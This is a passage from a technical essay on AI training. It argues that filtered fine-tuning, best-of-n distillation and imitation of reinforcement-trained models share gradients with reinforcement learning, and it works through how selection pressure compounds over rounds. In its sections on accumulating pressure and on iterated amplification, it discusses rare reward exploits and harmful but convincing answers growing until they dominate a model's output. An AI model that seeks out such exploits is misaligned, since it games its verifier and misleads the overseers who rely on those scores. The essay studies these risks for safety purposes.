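This is the average of R(x) · ∇log π(x) over the model's own samples. If the model writes N answers and the verifier accepts K of them, the rejected answers contribute zero, and the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ ∇log π(xᵢ), summed over the accepted answers

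Fine-tuning increases the average log-probability of the accepted answers, so its gradient is

(1/K) · Σ ∇log π(xᵢ), summed over the same answers

The two differ only by the factor K/N, which affects the size of the step but not its direction. Zelikman and colleagues give the same derivation for STaR and equate filtering out wrong answers with giving them zero reward.

Unlike simple filtering, GRPO also makes rejected answers less probable. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, with pass/fail rewards, GRPO amounts to weighted fine-tuning on both accepted and rejected answers. Subtracting the group's average score does not change the expected direction of the update, because the average of ∇log π(x) over the model's samples is zero.

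When there are several problems, the match is exact only if the developer keeps every accepted answer. If the model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, reinforcement training gives the first problem 50 times as much weight as the second, while keeping one solution per problem weights them equally. The samples must also come from the current model, so the match is exact only for the first step on each batch. If the developer keeps training until the model reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, it reaches the original distribution conditioned on passing, which *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the target of filtered distillation. Best-of-n and ideal reinforcement training also approach this distribution.

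When a model is trained on the results of a guided search, the guidance also affects what it learns. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) considers training on samples from a guided distribution q instead of the model's own distribution π. Unless the developer corrects for the difference, training optimizes a distorted reward, R(x) · q(x)/π(x). In the paper's example, the model writes one correct answer 1 percent of the time and another 4 percent of the time. Guidance raises the first rate to 10 percent and lowers the second to 2 percent, so the effective rewards are 10 and 0.5, although the verifier scores both answers 1.

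The hints in STaR and the scores of a process verifier in a tree search are both guidance of this kind. A model that learns from the search's output therefore also learns which routes the process verifier prefers, even if the final check treats all correct answers alike. Guidance can also weaken a KL penalty. If guidance makes every rewarded answer ten times as frequent, the penalty has a tenth of its intended strength relative to the reward. But when Kim and Barke trained a small Qwen model on problems it rarely solved, unguided training collapsed towards the few problems with early successes, and guidance delayed or prevented this.

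*GFT* (2026) shows that the equivalence also holds in reverse, because imitating any demonstration is mathematically a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing it exactly and 0 for anything else, weighted by 1/π(x). By that standard, predicting human text is also reinforcement training, so the equivalence alone can't show that imitation is dangerous. Safety depends on whether the model is rewarded for matching what a person wrote or for passing a verifier.

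### How pressure accumulates

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma models so that a single sample follows the same distribution as best-of-n. Their method updates its reference model during training, so later selection builds on earlier selection. They report that on several benchmarks it beat other methods of training on human feedback.

A short calculation shows how quickly this could add up. In a ranking of the base model's answers by score, the best of n samples falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ, as in the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues. If the model learns the best-of-n distribution exactly, one sample from the new model falls below u with probability uⁿ, and the best of n new samples with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). After m rounds the probability is u^(n^m), the same as for the best of n^m samples from the base model. The amplification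 cap is therefore n^m. With n = 16:

| Rounds | Samples drawn per prompt | Amplification cap | Divergence at most (nats) | Share of a top-scoring exploit that began at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 98% |
| 5 | 80 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | over 99.9% |

Five rounds of search and training, using 80 samples per prompt in total, match a single search over about a million samples. If an output scores highest but the base model writes it only once in a billion samples, it could appear about once in a thousand after those five rounds and make up 24 percent of answers after two more.

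These figures assume perfect learning, which takes unlimited data. A round with 10,000 prompts and 16 samples each produces 160,000 answers. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand samples would appear about 160 times. One that occurs once in a billion would almost certainly not appear, so the model could not learn it directly, but it might still become more common if the model generalized from milder exploits.

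STaR restarts from the original weights every round to avoid overfitting, but the effects of earlier selection carry over because the latest model generates the training text.

With a pass/fail verifier, further rounds add no selection pressure on a problem once every answer to it passes, though the loop can continue on harder problems. When scores are graded, a penalty can limit how much pressure builds up over rounds. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that a regularized version of repeated best-of-n distillation approaches a fixed distribution, and that the remaining distance to it shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from learning errors.

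### Imitating a model that rewards have shaped

A developer can avoid both search and rewards by fine-tuning a model on the written reasoning of a reinforcement-trained one. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with only 1,000 questions and reasoning from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Inserting "Wait" when the model was about to stop made it reason longer and raised the score to 56.7 percent. Voting among as many as 64 samples from the starting model did not match the fine-tuned model's score.

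The automatic grader marked only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 examples correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Imitation can therefore pass on much of what reinforcement training produced without a correctness filter.

Later models got much better results with this approach. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a model that ServiceNow trained from a base model without reinforcement training or preference optimization. It learned partly from the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement. The ServiceNow model scored 88 percent on AIME 2025 and matched an updated DeepSeek-R1 on an independent index of ten benchmarks.

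In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher, with 448,000 examples, to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 47.4 to 83.3 percent. Qwen's own reasoning model of that size scored 81.3. An early 30-billion-parameter version averaged 77.3 percent across mathematics, programming and science, slightly above the 76.8 of a comparable Nvidia model whose training included reinforcement. The students had already been instruction-tuned, so these results don't isolate the effect of imitation as well as Apriel's do.

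Reinforcement training sometimes works better than imitation. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement training with a 20-billion-parameter verifier scored 84.2 percent on IFEval, while imitating gpt-oss-120b scored 81.9 percent and made the model worse at mathematics. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that the teacher's ability limits the student's, and that students can overfit to a teacher's particular flaws.

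The largest recent projects tend to combine fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement training. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), the developers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples of another model's reasoning, then applied reinforcement training with GRPO. Their 550-billion-parameter model received only fine-tuning at this stage, but it started from a version that had already been through reinforcement training, so it would be wrong to classify it as imitative based on the last stage alone.

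The safety argument for imitation loses most of its support for a student of this kind. The student imitates a machine instead of people, so the rarity of catastrophic plans in human writing is little evidence about what the student will write. It can still be literally true that the fine-tuning did not reward the student for outcomes, as with s1. This is already doubtful for Apriel, because its developers discarded examples with incorrect results. Even where it is true, it offers little reassurance, because the teacher was rewarded for outcomes.

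A weaker, conditional argument still holds. A student that copies its teacher faithfully should do harm about as often as the teacher does on the same prompts, so evidence that the teacher is safe would also be evidence that the student is. The student has also had no opportunity to discover new exploits by trial and error. Its training data is a fixed set of text that people can inspect before using it. A small team could read all 1,000 examples used for s1, but not a set of 448,000. If the teacher shows some harmful behaviour once in 10,000 answers, the small set has about a 10 percent chance of containing an instance, and the large one would contain about 45 instances.

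More faithful imitation can make this worse. Yan and colleagues aim to teach the student the teacher's full range of outputs, and training on more varied samples raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 74.0 to 83.0 percent. But more varied samples could also include rare outputs that nobody wants the student to learn.

### Imitating a person who searches

Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, tries to use the loop while keeping a person in charge of every answer the model learns from. The person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, for example by giving each copy part of a question and combining the replies. Developers train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and the person then works with copies of the new model. Christiano hopes the model will become more capable while still giving answers that a careful person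 would endorse.

The person may also search, by asking for several answers and choosing the best. Researchers disagree about whether a model that imitates this stays within the limits of the person's search. Some argue that it does, because if the person cautiously compares ten answers and stops, a faithful imitator learns to give the best of ten rather than look for the highest-scoring answer of all. Others reply that imitation itself sets no limit, because a person free to do anything could start a search over every possible answer, and the imitator would learn to reproduce its result. Developers could tell the person to search only a little, but they would have to know how much search is safe and whether that is enough to produce useful answers.

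The limit applies within each round, but selection compounds across rounds. Suppose the person picks the best of four answers in each round, and each new model learns those choices exactly. Ten rounds are then equivalent to picking the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million, answers from the original model. If one original answer in 100,000 was harmful but convincing enough to win every comparison, such answers would make up about 1 percent of the output after five rounds and nearly all of it after ten. Dividing a question into parts adds to this selection pressure only if someone also selects among the replies.

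Some researchers see little difference in safety between imitating the answers a person selects and rewarding the model for answers the person approves. In both cases, the person judges an answer by reading it, not by what happens when someone acts on it. These researchers also expect rewards to give better performance. The two methods share a gradient when the imitated answers were themselves selected, which supports their view. Opponents think changing the objective is more likely to cause problems than training a larger imitator.

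The limit could also fail within a single model if it learns to imitate the process of improvement. In one thought experiment, a network learns from records of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to an Elo rating of 2500, then has to continue to 3500 without any change to its weights. Those who think this is possible note that a model could write out moves, estimates and corrections as text. Sceptics think that open-ended improvement needs weight updates with an objective other than imitation, and that such updates would undermine the safety argument. If improvement with fixed weights is possible, a model trained on short searches might run much longer ones, because its examples would teach it how to search without reliably teaching it when to stop.

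Developers can limit accumulation across rounds by setting a total cap in advance. With a cap of 256, for example, they could allow four rounds of choosing among four answers. The count has to include any selection or reinforcement training used to make the model that supplied the examples. Developers who train on the output of another company's reasoning model usually can't know how much there was.
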